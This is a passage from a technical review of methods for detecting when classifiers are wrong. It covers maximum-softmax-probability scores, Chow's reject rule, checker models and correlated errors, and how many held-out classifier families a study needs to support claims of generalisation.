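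### What eight successes rule out

Some studies report only whether a detector passed on each family of classifiers, for instance by reaching a recall of 0.70. Suppose it passes on all eight families in a study, and that the researchers drew those families independently and at random from the population they care about. If the detector would fail on a share p of that population, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)⁸, which is 5% when p is 31%. So at 95% confidence, eight successes out of eight are compatible with a failure share of up to 31%. Getting that limit below 5% takes 59 families with no failures.

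Studies that hold out whole families can still test far too few of them to support conclusions about other families. *Richness Is Not Evenness* (2026) tests a detector on 660 rows of data from language models in self-training, withholding each of three model families in turn. The main method's mean AUROC on the withheld families was 0.935. But even if a detector succeeded on all three, it could still fail on up to 63% of families. The paper sensibly presents the result as a sensitivity analysis on three families that had already been inspected.

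Even these limits are optimistic, because nobody draws benchmark classifiers at random. Researchers choose classifiers that earlier papers used and that they can download and run on their hardware. There is no list of all classifiers to draw from, and some that operators will use next year don't exist yet. The detector might do better or worse on those classifiers than on the benchmark, and the intervals above don't include that uncertainty.

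Different families aren't fully independent either. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) studied 17 models, from eight families, that answer questions about images. The question-by-question correlation between two models' accuracy averaged 0.67 within a family and 0.53 between families. From all the correlations on one benchmark, Bugaud estimated that the 17 models were equivalent to about three independent voters. By Kish's formula, the five models in the largest family count as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.67), or about 1.4 independent models.

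Some of this correlation presumably arises because some questions are hard for every model. A detector's recall could also differ considerably between two models that make similar errors, if one is more confident when wrong. So the figure of three doesn't apply directly to detector studies, but it is a reason to doubt that eight families amount to eight independent draws.

Researchers can also use a study's own results to estimate how many datasets it needs. *Generalizability of Experimental Studies* (Matteucci, Arzamasov and colleagues, 2024) defines generalizability as the probability that two independent repetitions of a study, with the same number of datasets, give similar results. The researchers applied this to a benchmark of methods for turning categories into numbers, and asked whether the same methods would come out best each time. To reach a 95% probability at a fixed tolerance,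 one configuration of the benchmark needed 28 datasets and another needed 47. Both had 30, so only the first had enough.

In *Kernel-based External Validity of Experimental Studies*, Matteucci and Neumann (2026) approximate how many datasets a study needs to keep the distance between two repetitions within a given tolerance. The number grows with the inverse square of the tolerance, so halving the tolerance takes four times as many datasets. Their estimates apply to the pool of conditions that the study used. They point out that extending the estimates to unseen conditions requires a pool that represents the population of interest. A pool of classifiers may not meet this requirement, because classifiers are not selected at random.

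### What to hold out

The data in a typical detector study form a grid, with a row for each classifier, a column for each dataset and, in each cell, that classifier's predictions on that dataset. The cells kept out of the detector's training determine what the test can show.

| Held out | Claim a good result supports | What the detector may have seen in training |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | It works on new data from familiar types of classifier | Every type of classifier in the test, and closely related datasets |
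| Individual classifiers | It works on another member of a known family | Close relatives of the test classifier, and the test datasets |
| Whole families | It works on a new family with familiar data | The test datasets |
| A family and a dataset together | It works on a new family with new data | Anything that supposedly separate families or datasets share |

SPROUT was tested on held-out datasets, so its results provide little evidence about new types of classifier. Holding out individual classifiers doesn't solve this if the test classifier's family also appears in training, because information leaks from one member of the family to another. Suppose the adjudicator trains on a 50-layer network and is tested on a 101-layer version with the same training images. The two networks will probably get many of the same inputs wrong, with similar confidence. The adjudicator can then do well in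 the test by learning which scores accompany this family's errors, even if it learns nothing that applies to other families.

Classifiers with different names can belong to the same family. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that random forests and XGBoost, which are both built from decision trees, make highly correlated errors on tabular data. A study that trained its adjudicator on one and tested it on the other could claim to have tested it on a new type of classifier, but the test would be fairly easy.

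A study of deepfake detection shows how misleading such leaks can be. In *Honest Fusion Evaluation for Cross-Domain Deepfake Detection*, Collins, Li and Nguyen (2026) combined the outputs of four models that judge whether a video is fake, much as an adjudicator combines uncertainty scores. They grouped 22 datasets into 12 families whose members share source identities or genuine videos. One method, which trains a classifier on the four models' internal features, appeared to beat calibrated averaging by 2.6 percentage points when they held out one type of manipulation at a time. The gain was significant in all 12 comparisons under that test, but in none when they held out whole dataset families.

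Holding out one dataset at a time had a similar effect on another learned method, which decides for each video which model to trust. That method looked better than averaging as long as related datasets remained in training. Other trained adjudicators could have the same problem, because a flexible rule can exploit material that datasets share, while plain averaging can't.

Collins and colleagues also had to correct how they grouped datasets into families. They had listed one dataset separately until an audit found that it shared genuine videos with another series, including 48 of the 178 genuine videos in one release. Classifiers can be hard to group for the same reason, because two networks with different names and architectures may have been trained on the same data.

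A leak doesn't always change the result. Qiu found that in an early split of GSM-Symbolic, easier or harder versions of most of the original questions used to estimate ρ appeared in the held-out data. Removing the overlap left the main finding unchanged to the second decimal place, but the error bars for another measure turned out less reliable than they had seemed. It is therefore more sensible to rerun the test after discovering a leak than to assume the finding is false.

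Holding out classifier families while keeping the same datasets creates a different leak. *KinyaMed* (2026) documents an extreme case in a text corpus. No family in the test set appeared in training, yet all 114,321 test rows used phrases that did, and the phrase determined the label. Shared datasets could cause a similar problem in a detector study. If every classifier does badly on one dataset, an adjudicator may learn to recognize that dataset from its typical scores and reject most predictions on it. It would then seem to work on a new classifier family without separating right from wrong predictions within the dataset.

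Ahmadian, Paoli and Montazeri (2026), in *Reliable evaluation and learning in multi-input biological association prediction*, found this kind of shortcut in models that predict which drugs act on which proteins. Some simple baselines that ignored the drug and used only the balance of positive and negative examples for each protein performed about as well as advanced models on conventional tests. When Ahmadian and colleagues balanced the positive and negative examples for each drug and protein, the baselines' performance fell close to chance.

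A simple safeguard for detectors is to calculate the AUROC separately in each cell of the grid. A score that only identifies the dataset is the same for every prediction in a cell, so its AUROC there is 0.5.

The strictest design holds out a classifier family and a dataset together. *SPRINT* credits Park and Marcotte with a useful way to organize similar tests of methods that predict whether two proteins interact. They sorted test pairs by whether both proteins, one or neither had appeared in training, and found that every method did significantly better on proteins it had seen in training. Nearly all earlier test sets consisted of pairs in which both proteins had appeared in training, although such pairs made up only 19% of a large database of human protein interactions.

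A detector study can sort its files in the same way. Suppose it has eight classifiers, in four families of two, and 20 datasets, with one file for each classifier on each dataset, for a total of 160. Holding out one family and five datasets leaves 90 files for training. Of the other 70 files, 30 have only a new family, 30 have only a new dataset, and 10 have both. If recall falls only in the files with a new family, the problem is the change of classifier family, and training on more datasets would not help much.

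Ahmadian and colleagues consider holding out both members of a pair overly restrictive, because it wastes data and still requires a check for close similarities between the training and test sets. Wasted data is less of a problem for a detector study, which can rotate the held-out family and datasets until it has used every file. Adding families is harder, and with only four, success on all of them is still consistent with failure on up to 53% of families in general.

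Studies of any design should report results for new families separately. *MIRAGE* (2026) criticizes the use of a single overall correlation to evaluate models that predict how strongly molecules bind to proteins, because that correlation mixes familiar protein families with new ones. For families with little public data, the correlations were only about 0.1 to 0.3. The benchmark had at most one protein for the newest families, too few to estimate anything.

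Averages over new families can also hide differences between them. *ModelLens* (2026) tests a system that predicts which AI models will do well on a task. Withholding whole families of language models from its training changed the main ranking measures by less than five percentage points, but the effect differed from family to family. An operator with one new classifier needs to know how much the effect varies as well as its average.

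### When a known mechanism can replace a larger sample

If we know why a detector works, and the reason applies to a new classifier, we can reasonably expect the detector to work there even if we have tested it on only a few others. For example, we don't need to test a mercury thermometer in many kitchens, because we know mercury expands with heat in all of them. The sampling argument leaves out this kind of knowledge, which we often have, because it uses only test results.

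Some detectors reject a prediction whenever a checker disagrees with it. If the base classifier is wrong and the checker is right, the two must disagree, so the detector's recall is at least as high as the checker's accuracy on the inputs the base classifier gets wrong. This bound holds for every base classifier, including those nobody has built yet, and we can prove it without running any experiments.

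How much recall it guarantees depends on the classifier, however. Suppose the checker is right on 95% of all inputs. If its errors are unrelated to the base classifier's, it will also be right on 95% of the inputs that the base classifier gets wrong, so recall is at least 95%. But if the base classifier is wrong on 5% of inputs and the checker is wrong on half of those, the guarantee drops to 50%. An operator therefore has to measure how often the checker is wrong when the base classifier is wrong. A hundred labelled errors from the new classifier would be enough to estimate this rate to within about ten percentage points.

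Classifiers may also share more errors in future. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors were more correlated when the models shared a developer or base architecture, and when they were individually more accurate. If image and tabular classifiers follow the same pattern, a checker that worked well on older classifiers will catch a smaller share of the errors of newer ones. Someone who understands why the checker works would know to look for this decline, which could not be found by testing a random sample of today's classifiers.

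In the deepfake study, Collins and colleagues prove an upper limit on the AUROC of any method that weights the models' scores separately for each video. The combined score always lies between the lowest and highest of the individual scores, so the best possible AUROC comes from giving every fake video its highest score and every genuine one its lowest. Doing that requires knowing in advance which videos are fake. The proof holds for any set of models and any dataset, but it does not show whether a practical method of this kind beats simple averaging. They had to test that on their 12 dataset families.

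Knowing the mechanism also helps in choosing what to test. For a checker-based detector, the hardest case is a base classifier with the same architecture and training data as the checker. For a detector based on MSP, it is a classifier that is very confident when it is wrong. A detector that does well on its hardest case has passed a harder test than one that does well on eight popular classifiers. We can't use hand-picked cases to estimate how many classifiers a detector would fail on, but if it fails on one of them, operators know which combinations to avoid.

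## How uncertainty scores behave on different classifiers

The mechanism behind the most common score, one minus the maximum softmax probability (MSP), has been known since 1970, when C. K. Chow studied systems that may withhold an answer. We can use it to work out when the score should suit an unfamiliar classifier and when it will fail. Scores from checkers work differently because they depend on how much the errors of two models overlap.

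### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and withholding an answer costs 0.2. If a prediction has a 45% chance of being wrong, answering has an expected cost of 0.45, so it is cheaper to withhold. If the chance is 4%, it is cheaper to answer. Chow's rule is to reject a prediction when its expected cost exceeds the cost of rejection. When all errors cost the same (known as 0-1 loss), the best uncertainty score for an input x is

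r(x) = 1 − P(ŷ | x)

Here ŷ is the class that the classifier predicts, and P(ŷ | x) is the true probability that x belongs to that class.

Few operators can put a number on how bad it is to withhold an answer. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) proved in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that the same score is still the best one if the operator instead caps the error rate and maximizes coverage, or sets a minimum coverage and minimizes errors, though the threshold differs. The result also holds for a fixed classifier that is far from perfect.

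A detector doesn't need the exact value of r(x), because any score that puts predictions in the same order will do. Franc and colleagues call s a proper uncertainty score if, for every pair of inputs,

r(x) < r(x′) implies s(x) < s(x′)

One minus the MSP therefore works on any classifier whose probabilities rank its predictions correctly, even if the probabilities themselves are wrong. This applies to decision trees as well as neural networks, but the ranking has to be checked for each classifier.

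A well-calibrated model does not necessarily give its correct predictions higher confidence than its errors. *What Can We Learn From the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) illustrates this with two imaginary models that predict share prices. The first is right 95% of the time and gives every prediction a confidence of 0.95. It is perfectly calibrated on average, but its confidence can't separate right from wrong predictions. The second is right only 40% of the time, with a confidence of 0.6 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong. Although it is badly calibrated, a detector could use its confidence to catch all its errors.

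Even a perfect uncertainty score has a limited AUROC, because a prediction with a 70% chance of being right is still sometimes wrong. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) simulated a classifier whose confidence in each prediction was the exact probability that it was right, with these probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. The AUROC was only 0.82. A lower AUROC on a new classifier may therefore mean that the classifier's errors are harder to predict, not that the score has stopped working.

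Chow's rule also changes when some errors are worse than others. If reading "stop" as "speed limit" is ten times as bad as reading it as "yield", the best score weights each possible error by its severity, whereas one minus the MSP weights all errors equally.

### MSP against more elaborate scores

In two benchmarks from 2022, MSP was surprisingly hard to beat. Jaeger and colleagues compared scores from several research fields on convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which scan an image with small filters, and on a vision transformer (ViT), which divides an image into patches and relates them to one another. None of the published alternatives beat a simple softmax baseline across a realistic range of data. The baselines were MSP itself and a version that averages the probabilities over many runs with random parts of the network switched off. Other scores did better mainly on images from classes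 that the classifier was not trained on.

The alternatives were also erratic. ConfidNet, for example, is an extra network that learns to predict the probability the classifier gives to the true class. It cut the error rate among accepted predictions, averaged over all thresholds, from 1.0% to 0.5% on tissue scans, but raised it from 6.2% to 14.3% on wildlife photographs. It was unreliable even though Jaeger and colleagues had trained it separately for each dataset.

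On the wildlife photographs, the averaging method lowered the same average error rate from 6.2% to 5.3% for the CNN but raised it from 8.6% to 11.3% for the transformer. Some of the change may come from the classifiers' accuracy, which this measure includes.

Bernhardt and colleagues compared nine scores on six medical datasets, ranging from microscope images of kidney cells to chest X-rays. No score consistently beat the softmax baseline, not even those that other researchers had found better for calibration or for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

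In October 2026, Kalita and Singh reported a broader comparison of MSP with perturbation consistency, which tests whether a prediction stays the same after small changes to the image. They rotated each image by two degrees, changed its brightness and contrast, added noise, blurred it, and compressed it. Label stability is the share of these six changes that do not alter the predicted class. Their consistency score averages label stability with a measure of how little the confidence changes.

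The tests covered 67 combinations of model and dataset with three random seeds each, for a total of 201 evaluations. The table shows the mean AUROC on unaltered data.

| Group of classifiers | Evaluations | MSP | Consistency score | Label stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNNs with frozen features | 48 | 0.876 | 0.819 | 0.700 |
| Transformers with frozen features | 36 | 0.891 | 0.855 | 0.707 |
| Networks trained fully on CIFAR-10 | 42 | 0.920 | 0.904 | 0.781 |
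| Mixed set of 13 models | 39 | 0.865 | 0.778 | 0.704 |
| Ensembles of output layers | 36 | 0.851 | 0.786 | 0.678 |

In the frozen CNNs, only the final layer was trained on the new dataset. For these networks, the consistency score was 0.057 behind MSP (95% interval 0.043 to 0.073) and did worse in all 16 combinations of network and dataset. It also made classification about 8 to 15 times slower.

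The five groups overlap, since the mixed set includes the frozen CNNs and transformers from the first two groups, and the ensembles use the same frozen CNNs. All of them are neural networks that classify images, so the experiment provides no evidence about decision trees or tabular data. But Kalita and Singh explain why consistency adds so little, and their explanation makes the result more likely to hold for other networks.

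Their explanation uses the logit margin, the gap between the highest logit and the next highest. They proved that a change to the image can alter the predicted class only if

margin ≤ √2 × displacement

where the displacement is the length of the vector by which the logits move. If the logits move by 2, for instance, a prediction with a margin of 4 can't change, but one with a margin of 1.5 can. The margin is already known before anyone alters the image, so label stability can add information only if wrong predictions move further than right ones with the same margin. On unaltered data they hardly did. Among predictions with similar margins, displacement detected errors with an AUROC of 0.515, which is close to guessing.

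One score, the average of the class probabilities over shifted and mirrored copies of an image, beat MSP on the fully trained networks, with an AUROC of 0.939 against 0.920. The two scores were equal on the mixed set. Averaging can give a better estimate of the probability that Chow's rule requires, whereas counting how often the predicted class changes discards most of the information in the class probabilities.

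Scores based on raw logits performed worse than MSP. On a set of landscape and street scenes, the frozen CNNs had a mean AUROC of 0.892 with MSP but only 0.722 with the highest logit. Adding the same number to every logit changes the highest logit but not the softmax probabilities that MSP uses.

### What spoils the order

MSP performs well on average, but its performance varies widely between classifiers. Galil and colleagues measured it on 523 publicly available ImageNet classifiers. The best, a large ViT, had an AUROC of 0.885 and could reach 99% accuracy on 47% of the images, or 95% accuracy on 80%. The worst was EfficientNet-V2-XL, a highly accurate CNN. No MSP threshold could raise its accuracy above 95%, however many predictions it withheld.

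Architecture alone doesn't explain the gap, because other ViTs trained differently did much worse than the best ones. Galil and colleagues could not find the cause in the training settings. They found that distillation, in which a network learns to reproduce another network's probabilities, almost always raised AUROC, often even when the copied network had a much worse AUROC.

Network size did not reliably predict AUROC either. Larger, more accurate networks had a higher AUROC in the DLA family but a lower one in the XCiT family.

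Several features of a classifier can disrupt the order in which an uncertainty score ranks its predictions, for reasons that we understand. One is label smoothing, which trains a network towards softened targets. With ten classes and a typical smoothing setting of 0.1, the target is 0.91 for the true class and 0.01 for each of the others. In theory, this preserves the order, because a network that fits these targets perfectly outputs 0.9q + 0.01 for a class with true probability q.

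Real networks don't fit perfectly, however, and they classify nearly all their training images correctly. With ordinary targets, a larger margin always reduces the training loss, so an easy image might end up with a margin of 15 and a harder one with 5. With softened targets, the loss is lowest at a margin of log 91, or about 4.5, and training moves both images' margins towards that value. The two images then have almost the same MSP, and small chance differences in training can determine which is higher.

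Mixup causes a different problem. It trains a network on blends of two images, and a blend of 70% cat and 30% dog has a target of 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog". The network learns to output the proportion of each class in the image. Photographs of a cat with a dog in the background might then get a low MSP even though "cat" is almost certainly the right label, while blurred photographs might get a higher MSP and be misclassified more often.

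A developer may still want to use such techniques because they can improve accuracy or calibration. But *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (Cattelan and Silva, 2023) cites several earlier studies in which optimizing for calibration could make error detection worse.

When logits are extreme, rounding alone can distort the MSP's ranking of predictions. The usual 32-bit arithmetic rounds the MSP to exactly 1 once the margin reaches about 17. Predictions with margins of 18 and 30 then tie, although the first is more likely to be wrong. Jaeger and colleagues found that rounding affected 82% of their ViT's predictions on CIFAR-10. It lowered the AUROC from 0.949 with 64-bit numbers to 0.859 with 32-bit numbers and 0.693 with 16-bit numbers.

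The CNN on the same data had smaller logits, and its AUROC was 0.937 with either 32-bit or 64-bit numbers. Testing the software only on that CNN would not have revealed the problem. Storing the logits with more digits or dividing them by a constant before the softmax fixes the problem.

A decision tree that grows without limit keeps splitting its training data until each final group contains a single class, and it assigns that class a probability of 1. Zoppi and colleagues found in *Fail-Controlled Classifiers* that the decision tree always predicted with probability 1. Its MSP was therefore the same for every prediction, so no threshold could separate correct predictions from errors.

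A random forest averages the outputs of many trees, so its probabilities vary, but they are closer to a vote count than to the probability that the prediction is correct. If 100 trees learned from much the same data, with no examples of one kind of attack, all 100 may vote "normal" when that attack appears. This may be one reason SPROUT's tabular adjudicator relied so little on MSP and entropy.

### Repairing a broken score

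A poor MSP doesn't necessarily mean that the network lacks the information to rank its predictions. Cattelan and Silva studied 84 ImageNet classifiers and changed only the way they calculated confidence from the logits. They subtract the average logit μ from each logit, divide by the overall size of the result, and use the highest value as the confidence:

confidence = max (z − μ) / ‖z − μ‖ₚ

The denominator is the p-norm, which measures the size of a list of numbers. With p = 2, it is the ordinary length of a vector. Cattelan and Silva choose p by testing values on labelled examples.

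For example, suppose one prediction has logits of 12, 9 and 0, for an MSP of 0.95, and another has logits of 4, 1 and 1, for an MSP of 0.91. After subtracting each prediction's average, the logits are 5, 2 and −7 for the first and 2, −1 and −1 for the second. With p = 2, the confidences are 0.57 and 0.82, so the order is reversed. The first prediction had the higher MSP largely because its logits were bigger, even though its second-highest logit was fairly close to its highest on that scale.

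With MSP, EfficientNet-V2-XL's error rate never fell below 5%, and at low coverage it rose as the network withheld more predictions. The new confidence score brought the error rate down to 2% at 55.3% coverage, not far behind the best ViT's 61.9%. With this score, accuracy almost entirely determined how well each of the 84 classifiers performed with rejection. The gains also held under distribution shift.

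Much of the difference that Galil and colleagues found between families therefore seems to come from how MSP is calculated. This is encouraging for transfer, but the correction needs labelled data for each new classifier. Cattelan and Silva needed at most one labelled image per class, or up to 1,000 images for ImageNet. So the method transfers when refitted, but we can't tell from these results whether one value of p would suit every classifier.

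Temperature scaling is a simpler adjustment, and its effect on ranking varies. On ImageNet, Galil and colleagues found that it usually raised AUROC, often by a lot. Most of the classifiers that improved had temperatures below 1, which make the probabilities more extreme, while those with temperatures above 1 tended to get worse. For Kalita and Singh's frozen CNNs, the average AUROC stayed at 0.876. The number of classes may explain the difference. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so the probability not assigned to the top class can be spread in many more ways than in Kalita and Singh's datasets, which have between four and ten.

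### When the input misleads the classifier

Chow's rule requires a score that ranks the inputs the classifier receives by their probability of error, and a change in those inputs can make a good ranking worse. Kalita and Singh tested the 14 fully trained networks on images with 19 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur and simulated weather. Under noise, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.38, and the consistency score detected errors better than the logit margin did, by 0.05 to 0.11 AUROC. Under blur, the consistency score did worse than the logit margin, by about 0.04.

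Most of the benefit under noise came from blurring, one of the six changes. A score that used only blurring had an AUROC of 0.878, compared with 0.753 for the margin. Blurring removes some of the noise, so a prediction that changes afterwards probably depended on the noise. Here the displacement provides information beyond the logits, because two images may have the same logits for different reasons.

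But the benefit did not carry over to unfamiliar corruptions. Kalita and Singh trained a rule to combine consistency with confidence, much as an adjudicator would, and varied the training data.

| Training data for the combined rule | Gain in AUROC under noise |
|---|---|
| Labelled images with the same corruption | 0.13 |
| Other corruptions, including other kinds of noise | 0.067 |
| Other corruptions, but no noise | 0.002 |
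| Unaltered images only | 0.009 |

When blur was withheld from training and then used for testing, adding the consistency score lowered the AUROC by 0.046. The score can therefore help an operator who expects noise and has labelled examples of it, but an operator who does not know what to expect cannot rely on it.

Adversarial attacks, which alter an image slightly to cause a confident error, can reverse the order. At the smallest attack size that Kalita and Singh tried, MSP separated unaltered from attacked images with an AUROC of 0.37, worse than guessing, because the attacked images had the higher confidence. The consistency score had an AUROC of 0.83. When the attack was also designed to produce stable predictions, the consistency score's AUROC could fall as low as 0.05, but in that case only 9% of the attacks still changed the prediction.

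### What a disagreement means

A second model can supply information that the base classifier's probabilities lack, but only if the detector compares the second model's output with the base classifier's. Zoppi and colleagues built one check that used Extra Trees, a variant of the random forest, to flag suspicious inputs. On a network traffic dataset, it rejected 22.2% of inputs whichever base classifier it was attached to, so it evidently ignored the classifier's answers.

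| Base classifier | Error rate | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 12.3% | 79% | 44% |
| Logistic regression | 24.5% | 21% | 23% |
| Naive Bayes | 26.9% | 6% | 7% |

Rejecting 22.2% of inputs at random would catch about 22% of the errors. The check was useful for the decision tree, no better than chance for logistic regression and much worse than chance for naive Bayes. It flagged the inputs that were hard for tree-based models, and the other two classifiers made most of their errors on other inputs.

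A checker that compares answers avoids this problem, but the share of disagreements that are errors by the base classifier depends on how accurate both models are. Suppose a task has two classes and a checker is right 90% of the time, with errors unrelated to those of the base classifier. If the base classifier is 80% accurate, it makes 200 errors in 1,000 predictions. The checker gets 180 of those inputs right and so disagrees. It also wrongly disagrees with 80 of the 800 correct predictions. Of the 260 disagreements, 180, or 69%, are errors by the base classifier.

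If the base classifier is 98% accurate instead, it makes only 20 errors. The checker disagrees with 18 of them, but also with 98 of the 980 correct predictions. Only 18 of the 116 disagreements, or 16%, are errors by the base classifier. The checker still catches 90% of the errors, and its AUROC is still 0.90.

With e for the base classifier's error rate and c for the checker's, the share of disagreements that are errors by the base classifier is

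e(1 − c) / [e(1 − c) + (1 − e)c]

When the two models are equally accurate, 50% of their disagreements are the base classifier's errors. If the base classifier is more accurate, most disagreements are the checker's mistakes. For 69% of disagreements to be errors by the 98% accurate classifier, the checker would have to be more accurate than that classifier, at 99.1%.

Disagreement with an old checker therefore becomes a less reliable sign of error as base classifiers improve. The checker raises more false alarms for each error it catches, even if its errors remain independent of the classifiers' errors.

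### Shared errors

Two classifiers are usually not independent. Zoppi and colleagues use two standard measures of how a pair differs. Disagreement is the share of inputs on which the classifiers give different answers, which an operator can measure without labels. Double fault is the share on which both are wrong, so measuring it requires the true classes.

In a task with two classes, models that are both wrong must give the same answer, so the detector misses every shared error. This gives

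recall = 1 − double fault / e

disagreement = e + c − 2 × double fault

With more classes, two wrong models may disagree, so the first formula gives only a lower limit on recall.

The next table shows the 90% accurate checker again, along with cases where it is wrong on 30% of the base classifier's errors instead of 10%. All counts are per 1,000 predictions.

| Base classifier's accuracy | Shared errors | Errors caught | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
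|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, independent errors | 20 | 180 | 80 | 90% | 69% |
| 80%, more shared errors | 60 | 140 | 40 | 70% | 78% |
| 98%, independent errors | 2 | 18 | 98 | 90% | 16% |
| 98%, more shared errors | 6 | 14 | 94 | 70% | 13% |

When the checker shares more errors with the base classifier, recall falls in both cases. With the weaker base classifier, though, precision rises, because more of the checker's mistakes fall on inputs that the base classifier also gets wrong, where they can't cause false alarms. A detector's precision can therefore rise simply because its checker has become less independent.

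Researchers often report a correlation between two models' errors instead of a double fault. If both models have an error rate of e and the correlation is φ, the checker repeats a share e + φ(1 − e) of the base classifier's errors. For two models that are each 90% accurate on a two-class task, Bugaud's average correlations of 0.53 between families and 0.67 within a family would give:

| Correlation of errors | Errors repeated by the checker | Recall |
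|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 90% |
| 0.53 | 58% | 42% |
| 0.67 | 70% | 30% |

A checker from another family helps at these values but recovers only a small part of the recall that independence would give. Bugaud's models could choose among many answers, so real detectors for such models might do better than the table suggests.

Zoppi and colleagues measured double fault directly on three tabular datasets. On average, the decision tree was wrong on 10.4% of inputs, and logistic regression was wrong on 8.4% even after withholding its less confident answers. Both were wrong (a double fault) on about 6% of inputs, compared with the 0.9% expected if their errors were independent. So logistic regression repeated more than half of the tree's errors, even though the two methods work quite differently.

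Most of this overlap comes from one dataset, MetroPT, which records faults in a control system. The Extra Trees check rejected 12.6% of MetroPT inputs for every base classifier. The decision tree, random forest, XGBoost and logistic regression were each wrong on more than 99% of the inputs rejected for them. Assuming that the check rejected the same inputs each time, any two of these classifiers must both have been wrong on about 99% of them.

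These inputs also account for nearly all the errors of the three tree-based models. Using any one of the four classifiers to check the decision tree would have caught only about 1% of the tree's errors. Naive Bayes is less accurate than the tree overall, but it was wrong on only 80% of the rejected inputs, so it would have caught about a fifth of the tree's errors.

This probably happened because Zoppi and colleagues removed all oil leaks from the training set to make the fault new to the classifiers. Unfamiliar inputs made up 12% of the test set, and most of the classifiers seem to have treated oil leaks as normal operation. Such tests probably overstate how many errors classifiers share on familiar data, but many operators want a detector to catch exactly this kind of new fault.

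### Checkers of the same kind

An exact copy of the base classifier never disagrees with it, so it catches no errors. A near copy, such as the same network trained from a different random starting point, disagrees on a few inputs, mostly close decisions. If the two are equally accurate and the task has two classes, exactly half of their disagreements are errors by the base classifier, however strongly their errors are correlated. The correlation determines only how many errors the near copy misses. If both networks are 90% accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.67, the near copy would catch 30% of the base classifier's errors and reject one correct prediction for each error caught.

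Perturbation consistency is an extreme version of this arrangement, because the classifier checks its own predictions using altered images. Label stability had a mean AUROC of only 0.68 to 0.78 in the five groups that Kalita and Singh tested. Among the frozen CNNs' predictions with an MSP of at least 0.90, it was 0.508, barely above chance. Label stability was therefore almost useless for detecting confident errors, for which an operator most needs a second opinion.

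Ensembling closely related models improves error detection only slightly. Kalita and Singh trained five output layers on the same frozen network and averaged their probabilities. The MSP of the average had an AUROC of 0.854, compared with 0.851 for a single output layer. Five networks with different features might have helped more, because all five output layers lacked any information the frozen network had failed to extract from the image.

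Gaps in the training data have a similar effect. In another experiment, Kalita and Singh removed 98% of the bird and cat images from a network's training data. The network then recognized only 9% of the birds and cats in the test set, but its predictions for these images stayed the same under 82% of the small changes, compared with 87% for a network trained on all the images. A detector based on stability would have accepted most of its errors on these images.

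A second network with the same gap in its training data would probably make the same mistakes, whatever its architecture. SPROUT is vulnerable to this problem even when the checker and the base classifier are different kinds of model, because it trains its checkers on the base classifier's training data. Averaging over several checkers reduces the effect of mistakes that only one of them makes, but it can't detect an error that all of them share.

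## Whether a trained detector works on models it was not trained on

Uncertainty scores behave differently from one classifier to the next, so a detector trained to weigh them on some classifiers may weigh them badly on another. The direct test is to apply a frozen detector to a model it was not trained on. The clearest tests of this kind date from 2026 and use language models. Two earlier detectors for image and tabular classifiers, RED and Rel-U, show what researchers had tested before then.

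### A new detector for every classifier

*Detecting Misclassification Errors in Neural Networks with a Gaussian Process Model* (Qiu and Miikkulainen, 2020) introduces RED, which learns to correct the MSP. For each training example, RED subtracts the MSP from a target of 1 if the classifier was right and 0 if it was wrong. With an MSP of 0.90, the difference is −0.90 for a wrong prediction and +0.10 for a right one. A Gaussian process then estimates this difference for each new prediction from similar training examples, where similarity depends on both the input and the classifier's probabilities. RED adds the estimate to the MSP, so an estimate of −0.40 lowers an MSP of 0.90 to 0.50.

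Qiu and Miikkulainen ran RED ten times on each of 125 datasets from UCI, a public collection of mostly tabular data. In every run they trained a new neural network and a new RED detector for it. RED's average precision, which summarizes precision over all levels of recall, was significantly better than MSP's on 87 datasets and significantly worse on none. Its AUROC was better on 61 and worse on one. RED also helped with two other kinds of neural network and with larger image networks, though the gains there were smaller. For one image network on CIFAR-10, average precision rose from 47.1% to 49.9%.

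Qiu and Miikkulainen conclude that adding RED to an existing network carries almost no risk. Their evidence supports this for a detector fitted to that network. If an operator kept the detector but replaced the network with another trained on the same data, RED would keep correcting for the old network's errors. The Gaussian process falls back on the plain MSP when an input is unlike its training examples, but here the inputs would resemble them.

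Rel-U, which Dadalto, Romanelli and colleagues (2023) introduced in *A Data-Driven Measure of Relative Uncertainty for Misclassification Detection*, learns which classes a particular classifier tends to confuse. It gives each pair of classes i and j a weight dᵢⱼ and computes

score = Σ dᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ

Suppose a road-sign classifier confuses only "stop" and "yield", so this pair has a weight of 1 and all other pairs have a weight of 0. A prediction with probabilities of 0.55 for "stop", 0.30 for "yield" and 0.15 for "speed limit" scores 2 × 0.55 × 0.30 = 0.33. If "yield" and "speed limit" swap probabilities, the score halves to 0.165, but the MSP and entropy stay the same.

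Dadalto and colleagues tested Rel-U on two network architectures, each trained with five methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Rel-U was tuned separately for each of the 20 combinations, using labelled examples. They measured the share of errors a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of correct predictions. By their count, Rel-U was the best of four detectors in 11 cases.

Which detector missed the fewest errors depended on the classifier and how it was trained. On CIFAR-10, Rel-U missed 18.3% of the errors made by a DenseNet with ordinary training, while MSP missed 32.7%. When the DenseNet was trained with mixup, Rel-U missed 37.6% and the Doctor detector missed 24.5%. For a ResNet trained with mixup, Rel-U was ahead again, at 19.0% against 26.8%. Dadalto and colleagues therefore advise users to validate the settings on their own data and model.

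A tuned Rel-U did better than Doctor on corrupted images without being retuned, but the classifier was still the one it had been tuned for. Neither study tested a trained detector on a different classifier, so their many successes show only that the methods work when refitted for each classifier.

### A detector trained on eight language models

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its counterpart to a misclassification is a wrong answer, which many researchers call a hallucination.

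Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, had eight language models answer questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. A judge model with access to the right answers marked each response. They trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B to read a question, the name of the answering model and its full response, and to predict whether the response was correct. The probability it assigns to "yes" is the detector's confidence.

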